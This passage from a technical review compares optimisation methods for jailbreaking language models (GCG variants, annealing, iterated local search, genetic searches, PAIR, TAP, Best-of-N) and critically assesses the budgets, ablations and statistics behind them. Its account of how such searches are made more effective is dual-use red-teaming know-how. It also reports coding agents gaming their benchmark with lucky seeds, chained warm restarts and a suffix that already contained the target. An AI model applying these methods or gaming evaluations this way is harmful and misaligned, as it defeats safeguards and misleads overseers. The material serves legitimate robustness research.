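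Warm restarts did little against R2D2, a model whose developers had trained it to resist GCG suffixes. The prompt alone succeeded on 8% of requests, and random search with self-transfer on 12%. A prompt with a different structure reached 90% before any search. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts in which a suffix follows the request. If so, a better starting suffix couldn't help much, because every run still used that structure. Independent runs can also share a weakness if they all use the wrong loss or the wrong prompt.

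Some papers use "restart" to mean having the model write another response to a finished prompt, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, rather than starting a new search. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for suffixes made of characters that don't appear on screen. They report that attacks on Vicuna-13B tended to succeed within three restarts of this kind, while Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B typically needed up to ten and Llama-3.1-8B needed more. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the word in the same sense for their attacks on Claude models. These counts show how often a prompt works and aren't evidence about whether a search should start over.

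Gao and colleagues call their warm restarts rounds. After each round, they use the suffixes that worked as starting points for the behaviours that are still unsolved, for up to five rounds. Most successes against Vicuna and Mistral came in the first two rounds, and those against the two Llama models came mainly in the second to fourth. The final success rates were 100% for Vicuna and Mistral, 98% for Llama-2 and 80% for Llama-3.1. Later rounds also gave each unsolved behaviour at least another 10,000 iterations, so some of the late successes might have come from the extra searching alone. Checking this would require a comparison with cold restarts of the same length.

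### Many short runs or one long one

A search that targets one behaviour can stop as soon as a response passes the judge. A suffix meant for many behaviours works on some and fails on others, so there is no clear point at which to stop, and the tester spends the whole budget and keeps the best suffix. If a run of L steps ends at or below some quality q with probability G(q), the best of N independent runs does so with probability G(q)^N. Siboni and colleagues used this relation to compare ways of dividing a budget, and found that runs of 10 or 20 revisions did about as well as the best mixture they could identify in hindsight.

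The relation assumes that the tester can tell which run was best. Suppose that one short run in five ends with a suffix that works on 70% of behaviours, and the others end with suffixes that work on 30%. Ten runs then include at least one of the better suffixes 89% of the time. But a tester who picks one of the ten at random has the same 20% chance of getting a better suffix as with a single short run. The benefit of many runs depends on how the tester chooses among them.

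Breadth-Oriented Suffix Search, the method that Xiao and colleagues introduce in *Breadth Beats Depth*, combines many short runs with a new selection rule. It can use GCG or one of its variants for the individual runs. The usual single run has 500 steps, and the method divides the same number as follows:

1. Run the search ten times for 30 steps each (300 steps). All ten runs begin from the same suffix and differ only in their random draws.
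2. Select four of the ten resulting suffixes.
3. Continue each of the four for another 50 steps (200 steps).
4. Choose the final suffix from all 14, the ten from the short runs and the four from the continuations.

The method combines cold restarts with a technique similar to Ashur and Har-Peled's paused runs, but it resumes only the runs that look promising.

The selection rule first counts the training behaviours on which each suffix brings the loss below a threshold, and favours suffixes whose count is close to the highest. It then ranks those suffixes by a weighted sum of their average loss over all 20 training behaviours and their average loss over the worst half. The overall average has a little more than twice the weight. Including the worst half keeps the easy behaviours from dominating the choice.

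Xiao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with three base searches: GCG, I-GCG and GJO, the variant that loosens the target. They also ran two partial versions, which use the new rule at only one of the two selection points and the plain average loss at the other. The attack success rates on the 200 test behaviours, averaged over three seeds, were:

| | GCG | I-GCG | GJO |
|---|---|---|---|
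| One run of 500 steps | 43.7% | 29.8% | 64.3% |
| Short runs, new rule for the four continuations only | 55.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |
| Short runs, new rule for the final choice only | 65.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| Short runs, new rule for both | 78.7% | 66.8% | 82.7% |

For GCG, the full method gained 35 points over a single run, far more than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points. Nearly 24 of the 35 points came from the rule used for the final choice. When the method already used short runs and chose the four continuations by the new rule, switching the final choice from the average loss to the new rule raised the rate from 55.0% to 78.7%.

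The table has no row for short runs with the average loss at both points, which would show the effect of breadth alone. If the two uses of the rule contribute independently, the missing rate for GCG would be 55.0 + 65.2 − 78.7 = 41.5%, slightly below the 43.7% of a single run. The same calculation gives 42.0% for I-GCG, 12 points above its single run, and 56.9% for GJO, 7 points below. These are rough estimates, since the two uses may well interact. Still, they give little reason to think that short runs would have beaten a long one for GCG without a better way to choose among the results.

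The short runs can still help, since they provide several suffixes to select from. But a single long run also passes through hundreds of suffixes, and none of the four rows applies the new rule to those. Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. The average success rate on seven other models was higher with several initial runs than with one, and often peaked at around ten. But more initial runs also provide more suffixes to select from, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of selection either.

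The suffixes also worked better on other models. The average success rate of GCG suffixes found on Llama-2 rose from 52.5% to 69.7% across the seven models. It rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma-7B. When Xiao and colleagues ran the search on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat instead of Llama-2, the success rate on that model rose from 70.5% to 81.0% for GCG and from 23.5% to 78.5% for I-GCG, but only from 71.5% to 72.5% for GJO. According to the caption of the table with these results, its standard deviations are placeholders, so readers can't tell whether the one-point gain for GJO is more than noise.

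The running times cast doubt on whether the budgets were equal. With GCG, 500 updates took 471 minutes as a single run but 195 minutes when split into short runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the time saved to the division into stages, but dividing the steps differently doesn't make each step faster. Some other difference between the two set-ups, such as running several searches in parallel, must account for it.

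Both models used for the search are small and old by the standards of late 2026, with seven and nine billion parameters, and were released in 2023 and 2024. Three seeds are enough to establish a gain of 35 points on one of them, but the smaller differences are less certain. For example, using the new rule only for the continuations gained 11.3 points with GCG, less than the 13-point gap between this GCG baseline and the one in *TACS*.

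## How do mutation and global resets get a search moving again?

A cold restart throws away the whole suffix, even if eighteen of its twenty tokens were useful. A stalled search can keep more by accepting a slightly worse suffix, changing a few tokens at random, or replacing part of a population of candidates. A global reset discards more than a cold restart because it also erases the settings the search has learned.

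### Accepting worse suffixes

Simulated annealing, which takes its name from the slow cooling of metal, tries one random change at a time. It accepts every change that doesn't raise the loss. If a change would raise the loss by Δ, the search accepts it with probability

exp(−Δ/T).

T is the temperature, which starts high and falls on a fixed schedule. The search often accepts worse candidates at first, but as T falls, it accepts almost nothing but improvements.

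In the two-token example, the search is stuck at AA (loss 2.0) and must pass through AB (2.4) or BA (2.6) to reach the best suffix, BB (0.4). At T = 0.5, it accepts a proposed move from AA to AB with probability exp(−0.4/0.5), or 45%, and a move to BA with probability 30%. If it proposes each of the four possible swaps equally often, it leaves AA on about 19% of steps. At T = 0.1, it leaves on only 0.5% of steps. The search is much less likely to leave BB, because the smallest increase in loss from there is 2.0, which it accepts only 1.8% of the time even at T = 0.5.

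Annealing doesn't detect stalls, since the temperature falls whether or not the search is stuck. The search can be left at AA if the temperature falls too early, and it uses up its budget on near-random moves if the temperature stays high too long.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, built T-GCG, an annealed variant of GCG that adds randomness at two points. T-GCG draws its shortlist of tokens at random, favouring those with better gradients, instead of taking the top-ranked ones. It then picks candidate b from the batch with probability proportional to exp(−Δ_b/T), where Δ_b is how much higher b's loss is than the lowest in the batch, instead of always taking the candidate with the lowest loss. Textbook annealing compares a candidate with the current suffix rather than with the best candidate in the batch.

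If a batch from AA contains all four swaps, GCG always moves to CA (2.3) and enters its cycle. With the T-GCG rule at T = 0.1, the search moves to AB or BA 29% of the time. But like GCG, it has to leave every string at the next step, even BB.

Tan and colleagues set T in proportion to the current loss. The search therefore becomes greedier as the loss falls, and a run stuck at a high loss keeps exploring without a separate check for whether it is stuck.

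The tests of T-GCG used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and AdvBench, the test set from Zou and colleagues' original work on GCG. When the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, the attack success rate rose from 68.7% with GCG to 73.6% with T-GCG. This 4.9-point gain is about as large as the GCG result's standard deviation of 5.1 points. When GPT-4o judged whether the responses were harmful, GCG scored 39.9% and T-GCG did about the same. Annealing may have produced more responses without a refusal phrase, but there is no sign that more of them were harmful. Doubling the temperature lowered the success rate under both judges.

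*Claudini* compared T-GCG with GCG on forcing a model to output a random string of tokens, a task that needs no judge. With the same amount of compute, T-GCG ended with a higher loss on all five models, averaging 9.95 compared with 4.43 for GCG. The temperature rule might be part of the reason. It sets the temperature in proportion to the loss, which is high because random strings are very unlikely outputs, and this may keep the search too random to make progress.

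### Changing a few tokens and searching again

Iterated local search keeps most of a stuck suffix and scrambles the rest:

1. Run an ordinary search until it stops improving.
2. Change a few tokens of the result at random.
3. Run the ordinary search again from there.
4. Keep the new result if it is at least as good as the old one. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a suffix has six tokens, each either A or B, and the loss depends only on the number of Bs:

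| Number of Bs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The ordinary search makes the best single swap at each step and stops when no swap lowers the loss. It gets stuck at no Bs and again at three Bs. If step 2 always changes two tokens, a run might go as follows:

| Round | Current suffix | After changing two tokens | After the ordinary search | Result |
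|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAAAAA (2.0) | ABAABA (2.3) | BBAABA (1.2) | Keep |
| 2 | BBAABA (1.2) | AAAABA (2.5) | AAAAAA (2.0) | Go back |
| 3 | BBAABA (1.2) | ABBABA (1.2) | ABBABA (1.2) | Keep |
| 4 | ABBABA (1.2) | BBBBBA (1.5) | BBBBBB (0.3) | Keep |

The first round always succeeds in this landscape, because any two changes to AAAAAA give two Bs, and the best swap from there adds a third. At three Bs, 3 of the 15 possible pairs of tokens are both As, and changing such a pair to Bs leads to the best suffix. This stage therefore takes five rounds on average, and the whole search takes six.

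The search depends heavily on how many tokens are changed per round. With one change, it would never leave AAAAAA, because the best swap from a suffix with one B always turns that B back into an A. Redrawing all six tokens is equivalent to a cold restart. A random suffix has five or six Bs only 7 times in 64, so cold restarts would need about nine runs on average.

The advantage of iterated local search over cold restarts grows with the length of the suffix. If a suffix consisted of two such blocks and its loss were the sum of their losses, a cold restart would have to start well in both at once, which happens about once in 84 runs. Iterated local search can solve one block, keep it, and then work on the other.

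The acceptance rule matters less in this example. A search that kept every new result, even a worse one, would sometimes drop from three Bs back to none, and would need seven rounds on average instead of six. In other searches, a rule that rejects worse results can cause stalling, because the search may have to pass through a worse local optimum to reach a better suffix.

GCG doesn't stop at a local optimum, so step 1 also needs a way to detect when the search has stopped improving. A common one is a patience rule, which triggers when the best loss has not fallen for P steps. Because it tracks the best loss so far, it detects the cycle between AA and CA, which the convergence test in TAO-Attack misses.

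Choosing P means trading false alarms against wasted steps. Suppose a healthy search has a 5% chance of improving at each step. It then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of going 20 steps without improvement, so a patience of 20 would often interrupt a search that was still working. A patience of 60 lowers this chance to about 5% but wastes 60 steps on each real stall. Improvements usually become rarer as a search goes on, so a fixed P causes more false alarms late in a run. False alarms do less harm in iterated local search than with cold restarts because the program keeps the old suffix.

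### Escape methods written by coding agents

*Claudini* reports the most extensive trial of such methods. When tuning stopped producing gains, its coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, began adding ways to escape local optima.

The best agent-written method succeeded on 32 of 40 held-out requests (80%) against the screening model, 13 more than the best earlier method. (*Claudini* calls the earlier method I-GCG, but it is a different algorithm from the I-GCG of Jia and colleagues.) The agent-written method used iterated local search, which changed some tokens of the best suffix at fixed intervals of the budget rather than waiting for a stall. It also used new settings and stacked swaps, which were taken from Jia and colleagues. No experiment removed only the iterated local search, so its share of the 13 extra successes is unknown.

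Two other results suggest that its share may be small. A separate run of the agent produced a method without iterated local search that succeeded on 30 of the 40 requests, only two fewer than the method with it. However, an appendix lists the same method at 40%, or 16 requests, which would make the gap much wider. The agent also tried iterated local search during that run, but it reached a training loss of 2.13, worse than the 1.19 of a method the agent already had. The agent tried only one version of iterated local search, though, and had tuned the better method many times.

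Cooling gave an equally unclear result. In the same run, the agent gradually lowered the temperature to make the choice of token swaps less random, and the training loss fell from 1.84 to 1.19 after more than 20 variants. The method that later succeeded on 30 requests reached a loss of 1.20 with a constant temperature.

Training loss was a poor predictor of held-out loss. The agents developed their methods on a single request. Three of the strongest earlier methods reached losses of 0.01 to 0.03 on that request, but 0.91 to 1.23 on the held-out requests. The winning method had a higher training loss, 0.13, but a held-out loss of only 0.23.

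A second task measured optimisation more directly. The agents had to force a model to output ten random tokens using a suffix of 15. Here the lowest loss came from a method without any stall-triggered changes:

| Agent-written method | Further tuned variants | Lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No stall-triggered changes | 46 | 0.116 |
| Random token changes after a stall | 21 | 0.369 |
| Return to the best state, then random changes | 5 | 0.899 |
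| Copies of the best candidate replace the worst | 0 | 1.573 |

The losses rank in the same order as the amount of tuning, so the table doesn't show that the escape methods were harmful. Still, the agent added random changes after it had reached 0.116, and 21 variants failed to beat that figure. Unlike GCG, the leading method adjusts continuous stand-ins for the tokens and works on several suffixes in parallel, which could make stalls less of a problem.

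For comparison, *Claudini* ran Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. The lowest loss was 1.41, about twelve times the agent's. The agent's advantage was smaller on held-out strings, where its method had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best earlier method after tuning. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's method did slightly worse than untuned GCG, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15.

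The same method did well on a quite different task, prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that the model processes. It succeeded in all 50 test cases against a 70-billion-parameter model specially trained to ignore such instructions, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded in 82%. The agent had developed its method on three unrelated models and had never worked on prompt injection.

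The agents depended heavily on earlier work. When the Claude agent started with only GCG instead of the full library of 33 methods, its best loss on the random-string task rose from 0.12 to 2.12. The best loss for an agent built on GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. The GPT-5.5 agent also started its search with the target already in the suffix, which was possible because a 15-token suffix has room for the ten target tokens. This gave a held-out loss of 0.04, lower than any of the real improvements to the search, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

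In the work on the screening model, the Claude agent ran out of legitimate improvements and began searching for lucky random seeds and starting each run from the suffix the previous run had found. The training loss fell to 0.028, but these shortcuts did not help on held-out requests. A chain of warm restarts can look like a better algorithm if the budget counts only the last run.

### Replacing part of a population

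A genetic search keeps several candidates at once and replaces most of them in each generation. It works as follows:

1. Score every candidate in the population.
2. Copy the best few, called elites, into the next generation unchanged.
3. Choose parents from the rest of the population and the elites, favouring high scores. In tournament selection, the search draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them.
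4. Combine parts of two parents into a new candidate. This is crossover.
5. Mutate each part of the new candidate with some small probability, the mutation rate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the next generation is full, then return to step 1.

Crossover can make jumps that single swaps can't. In the six-token landscape, BBBAAA and AAABBB are both stuck at 1.2. Joining the first half of BBBAAA to the second half of AAABBB gives BBBBBB, the best suffix. But crossing BBBAAA with a copy of itself just gives BBBAAA. As the descendants of a few good candidates take over the population, crossover produces fewer new suffixes, and the search relies more on mutation. Elites ensure that the best score never falls, but they also speed up this takeover.

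A higher mutation rate restores variety at the risk of breaking up good candidates. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, describe a genetic search called AE-CoT that adjusts the rate as it goes. It assembles each candidate from nine interchangeable parts and keeps a population of ten. The mutation rate starts at 0.1 and stays between 0.1 and 0.3. Within that range, it rises by 0.1 after a generation in which the best score did not improve and falls by 0.1 after one in which it did. At 0.1, mutation leaves all nine parts unchanged about 39% of the time. At 0.3, this happens about 4% of the time, and an average of 2.7 parts change.

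This stall detector is crude. The score is a whole number from 0 to 5, so the best score can stay the same while the rest of the population improves. The detector also has few chances to trigger, since a run lasts at most three generations. In a test on five behaviours, the search made 10 to 32 calls to the target, and the shortest run made only enough calls to score the first ten candidates.

On o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, AE-CoT succeeded on 90% of behaviours with the adaptive rate and 60% without it. Removing the multi-generation search lowered the success rate only to 80%. This is hard to explain if the adaptive rate works as intended, because a single-generation search has almost no opportunity to adapt. All the rates here are multiples of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten behaviours, in which case the gap between 60% and 80% is only two behaviours.

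A comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash, run in its reasoning mode, is more informative because it tested other ways of setting the rate:

| Mutation rate | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 206 seconds |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 90% | 296 seconds |
| Falling on a fixed schedule | 90% | 289 seconds |
| Random in each generation | 88% | 562 seconds |

If this test used the 50 behaviours of the main experiments, the adaptive rate solved every behaviour that the fixed rate solved, plus five more. Two equally good methods that disagreed on five behaviours would split them this unevenly about 6% of the time. AE-CoT scored 96% on the same model in the main experiments, so repeated tests of one method can differ by several points. The adaptive rate probably saves some time, but the evidence that it solves more behaviours is weak.

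*ContextualJailbreak* preserves variety in a different way. It stores every scored candidate for a behaviour and shows up to two of them to a language model, which writes the next one. The program groups stored candidates by score and chooses group i with probability

p_i = 0.9 · exp(s_i/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_j/τ) + 0.1/K,

where s_i is the group's score, K is the number of groups and τ is a temperature. The last term guarantees each group a minimum chance. With three groups that have scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and a temperature of 0.1, the best group has a 92% chance and the worst still has 3%.

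The temperature falls as the program stores more candidates, but the schedule covers the whole experiment. With 50 behaviours, the temperature falls by at most 2% of its starting value during the search on any one of them. Because the search cools so little and has no stall detector, it relies for protection against stalling on the minimum chance for each group and a random choice among five types of mutation at every attempt.

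More types of mutation would not necessarily have helped. In a preliminary run, the researchers ranked nine types by how much each contributed, then added them to the search in that order. The first three already did well, and the next two gave the largest further gains. Adding the other four did not help and sometimes lowered the success rate. The fourth and fifth types were among the most productive overall, especially at moving the search to higher harm scores on the most resistant models.

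On gpt-oss-120B, the most resistant of four open models, the search reached the maximum harm score for 28% of behaviours within 10 attempts, 46% within 50 and 72% within 100. It gained more in the last 50 attempts than in the 40 before them, so it had not stalled when it reached the 100-attempt limit. Without a comparison with 100 independently written candidates, we can't tell how much of the progress came from feedback and how much from extra attempts.

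### Resetting what the search has learned

For plain GCG, a cold restart and a global reset are the same, because the only thing the search carries from step to step is its current suffix. A version with momentum also carries a running average of past gradients. If a restart replaces the suffix but keeps the average, the first steps of the new run partly follow gradients computed at the old suffixes. Searches that learn which mutations work also have that learned information to reset.

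Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, describe a genetic search with five levels of restart. A language model performs the mutations and crossovers, and the program tracks how often each mutation strategy succeeds. The population has 24 candidates, including three elites. The mildest restart raises the mutation rate and leaves the elites and the statistics alone. The levels above it keep fewer elites and give the old statistics less weight. The highest level resets the statistics and clears the program's record of which strategy families it has used up.

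Each new strategy begins with an estimated success rate of one half, as if it had already succeeded once and failed once. After 18 failures in a row, the estimate is 1/20, so the search rarely tries the strategy again. A reset returns the estimate to one half. This helps if the strategy failed only because the earlier candidates were unsuited to it. If the strategy doesn't work on the target, the search uses more calls before the estimate falls again.

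The stall detector checks whether the attack success rate has improved by a minimum amount over a recent window. The window is 10 generations when the success rate is low, 15 in the middle range and 20 when the rate is at least 80%, because improvements are harder to find when the rate is already high. Repeated stalls trigger stronger restarts, and the program stops if the stall persists after three restarts. A run that moved up one restart level at a time would therefore never reach the two strongest levels.

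The rule is also hard to reconcile with most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, which attacked one behaviour at a time. In these experiments, the success rate is zero until the run succeeds and ends. If stalls were detected from this rate alone, every window of 10 generations before then would count as a stall, and the limit of three restarts would end an unsuccessful run after about 40 generations. The longest recorded run lasted 266 generations, so the software presumably works somewhat differently from the description.

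No experiment isolates the restarts. The ablation removed four other components one at a time, using 50 behaviours and up to 100 generations for each:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 98% |
| No analysis of failed attempts | 100% | 94% |
| No crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Random choice of mutation strategy | 88% | 90% |
| No elites | 90% | 94% |

Crossover and the learned choice of strategy seem to help, but each configuration ran only once, and no single comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without elites, the best candidates that are normally kept, the search succeeded on five fewer behaviours on one model and two fewer on the other. This gives some support to keeping them, although restarts above the mildest level deliberately keep fewer.

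Most of these runs also ended too early for a restart to matter. In the ablation, the full method typically solved a behaviour within three generations, well before the shortest window ended. In other experiments where the researchers recorded calls, the first population already contained a success for more than half of the behaviours. In most of those runs, that population included prompts that had worked on earlier behaviours. A useful test of the restart levels would use only behaviours still unsolved after the first window and compare runs with and without restarts at the same number of calls.

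## Do search methods beat a single gradient attack at equal cost?

The answer depends on whether the comparison equalises steps, calls to the target model, calls to a second model that writes prompts, or computing operations. An attack that uses few of one can use very many of another, and most published comparisons equalise only one.

### The cost of one step

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare attacks by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) they use, meaning individual additions and multiplications. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs, because each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. They count the gradient in a GCG step as three such runs.

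Suppose the target has 7 billion parameters, and a request with its suffix is 100 tokens long. One run then takes 1.4 trillion FLOPs (1.4 TFLOPs). At the usual settings, a GCG step runs the target on 512 candidates (717 TFLOPs) and computes one gradient (4 TFLOPs). Having the target write a 250-token response to check for success adds 3.5 TFLOPs.

A PAIR step consists of one response from the target (3.5 TFLOPs) and one call to the attacker model, the second language model that rewrites the prompt. If the attacker model also has 7 billion parameters and handles 600 tokens per call, the call takes 8.4 TFLOPs. Leaving out the judge, the two steps compare as follows:

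| | One GCG step | One PAIR step |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the target | 1 | 1 |
| Candidates scored by running the target | 512 | 0 |
| Calls to an attacker model | 0 | 1 |
| Computing operations | 725 TFLOPs | 12 TFLOPs |

One GCG step is equal to one PAIR step when measured in steps or responses, but it takes about as many computing operations as 60 PAIR steps. A full GCG run of 500 steps takes about as many operations as 30,000 PAIR steps.

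FLOPs are also an imperfect measure, because a graphics processor can score hundreds of GCG candidates at once, whereas a model has to write a response one token at a time. GCG's disadvantage in running time may therefore be smaller than its disadvantage in FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues used 128 candidates per step, and at that setting a GCG step takes about 16 times as many FLOPs as a PAIR step in the example above. Ten steps on each of 200 behaviours took them 3 to 10 hours on one processor with GCG, and 0.5 to 1 hour with PAIR.

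Outsiders usually can't calculate the FLOPs for a commercial model, because the company doesn't publish the model's size. He et al. therefore compare attacks by target calls, counting every response the target generates. Anyone can count these, and they are often the scarcest resource, since providers limit how many requests a user can send and may suspend accounts that send harmful ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that its team lost their OpenAI account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming.

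Calls to an attacker model are the least uniform unit of comparison. Across more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* found that more capable models make better attackers and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Ten calls to a weak attacker model may therefore achieve less than one call to a strong one.

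### Three searches without gradients

Best-of-N is the simplest black-box search. It randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends the result to the target and asks a judge whether the response counts as a success. If not, it starts again from the original request with new random changes, up to N attempts in total. Because the search is memoryless, it can't stall, but it also can't build on a near miss. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the search succeeds within 5 attempts 14% of the time and within 100 attempts 95% of the time.

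In PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt after each failed attempt, using the goal, the target's response and usually a score from a judge. This repeats until the judge accepts a response or the budget runs out. Each such chain of attempts is called a stream. A tester can run one long stream or many short ones, just as they can choose between one long GCG run and several restarts. A long stream can stall if the attacker model keeps making small variations on an approach that the target always refuses.

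TAP extends PAIR from a chain to a tree. The attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, and an evaluator discards any that have drifted from the original request, so they use no target calls. The target answers the rest, a judge scores the responses, and only the best-scoring prompts go on to the next round. In He and colleagues' set-up, the tree starts from three prompts, each prompt has three revisions, and at most ten prompts survive a round. Keeping several prompts makes it less likely that one bad line of attack will use up the whole budget. TAP also needs more calls to the attacker model, since some revisions never reach the target.

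### Equal calls to the target

He and colleagues tested these three searches and eight other black-box attacks with up to 100 target calls per behaviour. On the 200 *HarmBench* behaviours with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100 calls. Which of the two appears stronger would therefore depend on which budget a paper reported.

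The lead at 100 calls is small. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different attacker model, it shrank to three points. Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model, so its own results should have stayed the same, but on another target, gpt-oss-20B, they went from 92.0% to 85.5%. The averages over five target models on *JailbreakBench* are better evidence of a reversal:

| Target calls | Best-of-N | PAIR | TAP |
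|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 36.8% | 45.2% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 54.4% | 71.6% |

PAIR gained 29 points over the first four extra calls and only 11 over the last 70. He and colleagues ran PAIR as a single stream of up to 100 steps, which may have stalled. The behaviours still unsolved after 30 calls may also have been the hard ones. Running the same 100 calls as many short streams would help separate the two explanations.

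Which search method does best depends as much on the target model as on the budget. With 100 calls on *HarmBench*, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N on GPT-4o (85.0% against 54.5%) but a lower one on gpt-oss-120B (22.5% against 71.0%). Search isn't always necessary. A fixed set of eight hand-written templates, tried one after another, averaged 90.7% over the five targets, more than Best-of-N, PAIR or TAP achieved with 100 calls.

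ReNeLLM had the highest success rate at every budget in the table, averaging 40.4% at one call and 99.4% at 100. It needs few target calls because an attacker model first rewrites the request, and a filter sends the rewrite back if it no longer looks harmful. To reach 60% on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but an average of 17.5 attacker calls per behaviour, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. If each attacker call uses 8.4 TFLOPs, as in the earlier example, the attacker model alone uses about 147 TFLOPs per behaviour in ReNeLLM and 60 in PAIR. ReNeLLM is the better choice if the target is likely to block the account, and PAIR is better if computing power is scarce.

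None of the 11 attacks uses gradients, so the results don't show whether any of them would beat the gradient attack GCG. They do show that the ranking of the black-box searches changes as the budget grows.

### Equal computing operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues did include GCG. For each attack and target, they drew a risk-compute curve, which plots the share of behaviours on which the attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs spent per behaviour. They also recorded the FLOPs at which the curve reached 50%. Their results on *HarmBench*, averaged over ten seeds with at most ten steps per run, include:

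| Target | GCG: success | PAIR: success | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR: TFLOPs to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 99% | 20 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 400 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | not reached | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 189 | 45 |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 31% | 42% | not reached | not reached |

On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR reached a 50% success rate with about a tenth of the computation GCG needed. A third attack, which picks one of eight templates at random at each step, needed only 23 TFLOPs and reached 94% within ten steps. So the fact that PAIR used less computation than GCG doesn't show that its feedback loop was useful on this model.

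Ten steps is very short for GCG, which usually runs for 500. With 128 candidates per step, ten steps test 1,280 suffixes, or 0.5% of the 256,000 in a standard run. At least half of the 20 starting tokens are unchanged at the end. The 36% success rate on Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence of what a full GCG run could do.

But ten GCG steps at these settings take far more computation than ten PAIR steps, so the cap doesn't make a comparison by computation unfair to GCG. GCG still succeeded less often on four of the five targets in the table and tied on the fifth. More steps would raise its success rate, but also the computation it needs. On Qwen3-4B, where PAIR had already reached 98%, a longer GCG run could hardly do better. On Tulu3-8B-SFT, where PAIR reached only 42%, the question is still open. Settling it would require running PAIR for thousands of steps alongside a full GCG run.

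The judging favoured PAIR because the judge was shown the latest prompt rather than the original behaviour, so the attacker model could be credited with a success after changing the subject. In one published example, the behaviour was about downloading pirated files without being caught. By the tenth step, the prompt had become a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe. GCG can't change the subject this way because the original request stays in the prompt. Nobody has measured how many of PAIR's successes are of this kind.

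The compute totals may also be unreliable. By the formula, a single GCG step on a model with 8 billion parameters should take at least 168 TFLOPs at the shortest input length that Ehghaghi and colleagues give. But their table lists a total of only 59 TFLOPs for GCG to reach 50% on the base version of Tulu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. Some of the lengths or totals must be wrong, and the narrow error bars on the totals don't account for this kind of mistake.

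Counting FLOPs can also make a model look more robust just because it is larger. GCG needed 20 times as many FLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B as on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as a sign of greater resistance. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each candidate takes about 15 times as much compute to score. GCG's success rate also fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence that the larger model was harder to attack.

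Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) also compared attacks by FLOPs in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They tested optimisation, repeated rewriting, sampling and genetic search on several model families, and fitted each attack's results with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to be the most efficient. To find out why, they compared updates made from the same starting state and found that rewriting improved the prompt more effectively. A single rewrite can change the prompt's whole approach, which a GCG step can't do.

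### When GCG runs at full length

GCG does considerably better relative to PAIR when runs are longer. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks with *HarmBench*'s settings on ten models, each given a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) telling it to be safe. GCG's success rate averaged 28% and PAIR's 13%, and GCG's was higher on nine of the ten models. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's rate was 36% and PAIR's was 4%.

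Boreiko and colleagues tracked FLOPs but let each attack stop by its own rule, so PAIR and GCG used different amounts of computation. Their results show that GCG can succeed where PAIR, run for its usual length, fails, but not that GCG is the better use of a fixed amount of computing power.

The best attack in their comparison was the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses no gradients. Its success rate averaged 89%, 61 points higher than GCG's, and it also did best when they took FLOPs into account. But it used a hand-written template around each request and GCG didn't, so much of the gap may come from the template rather than from how the search picks tokens.

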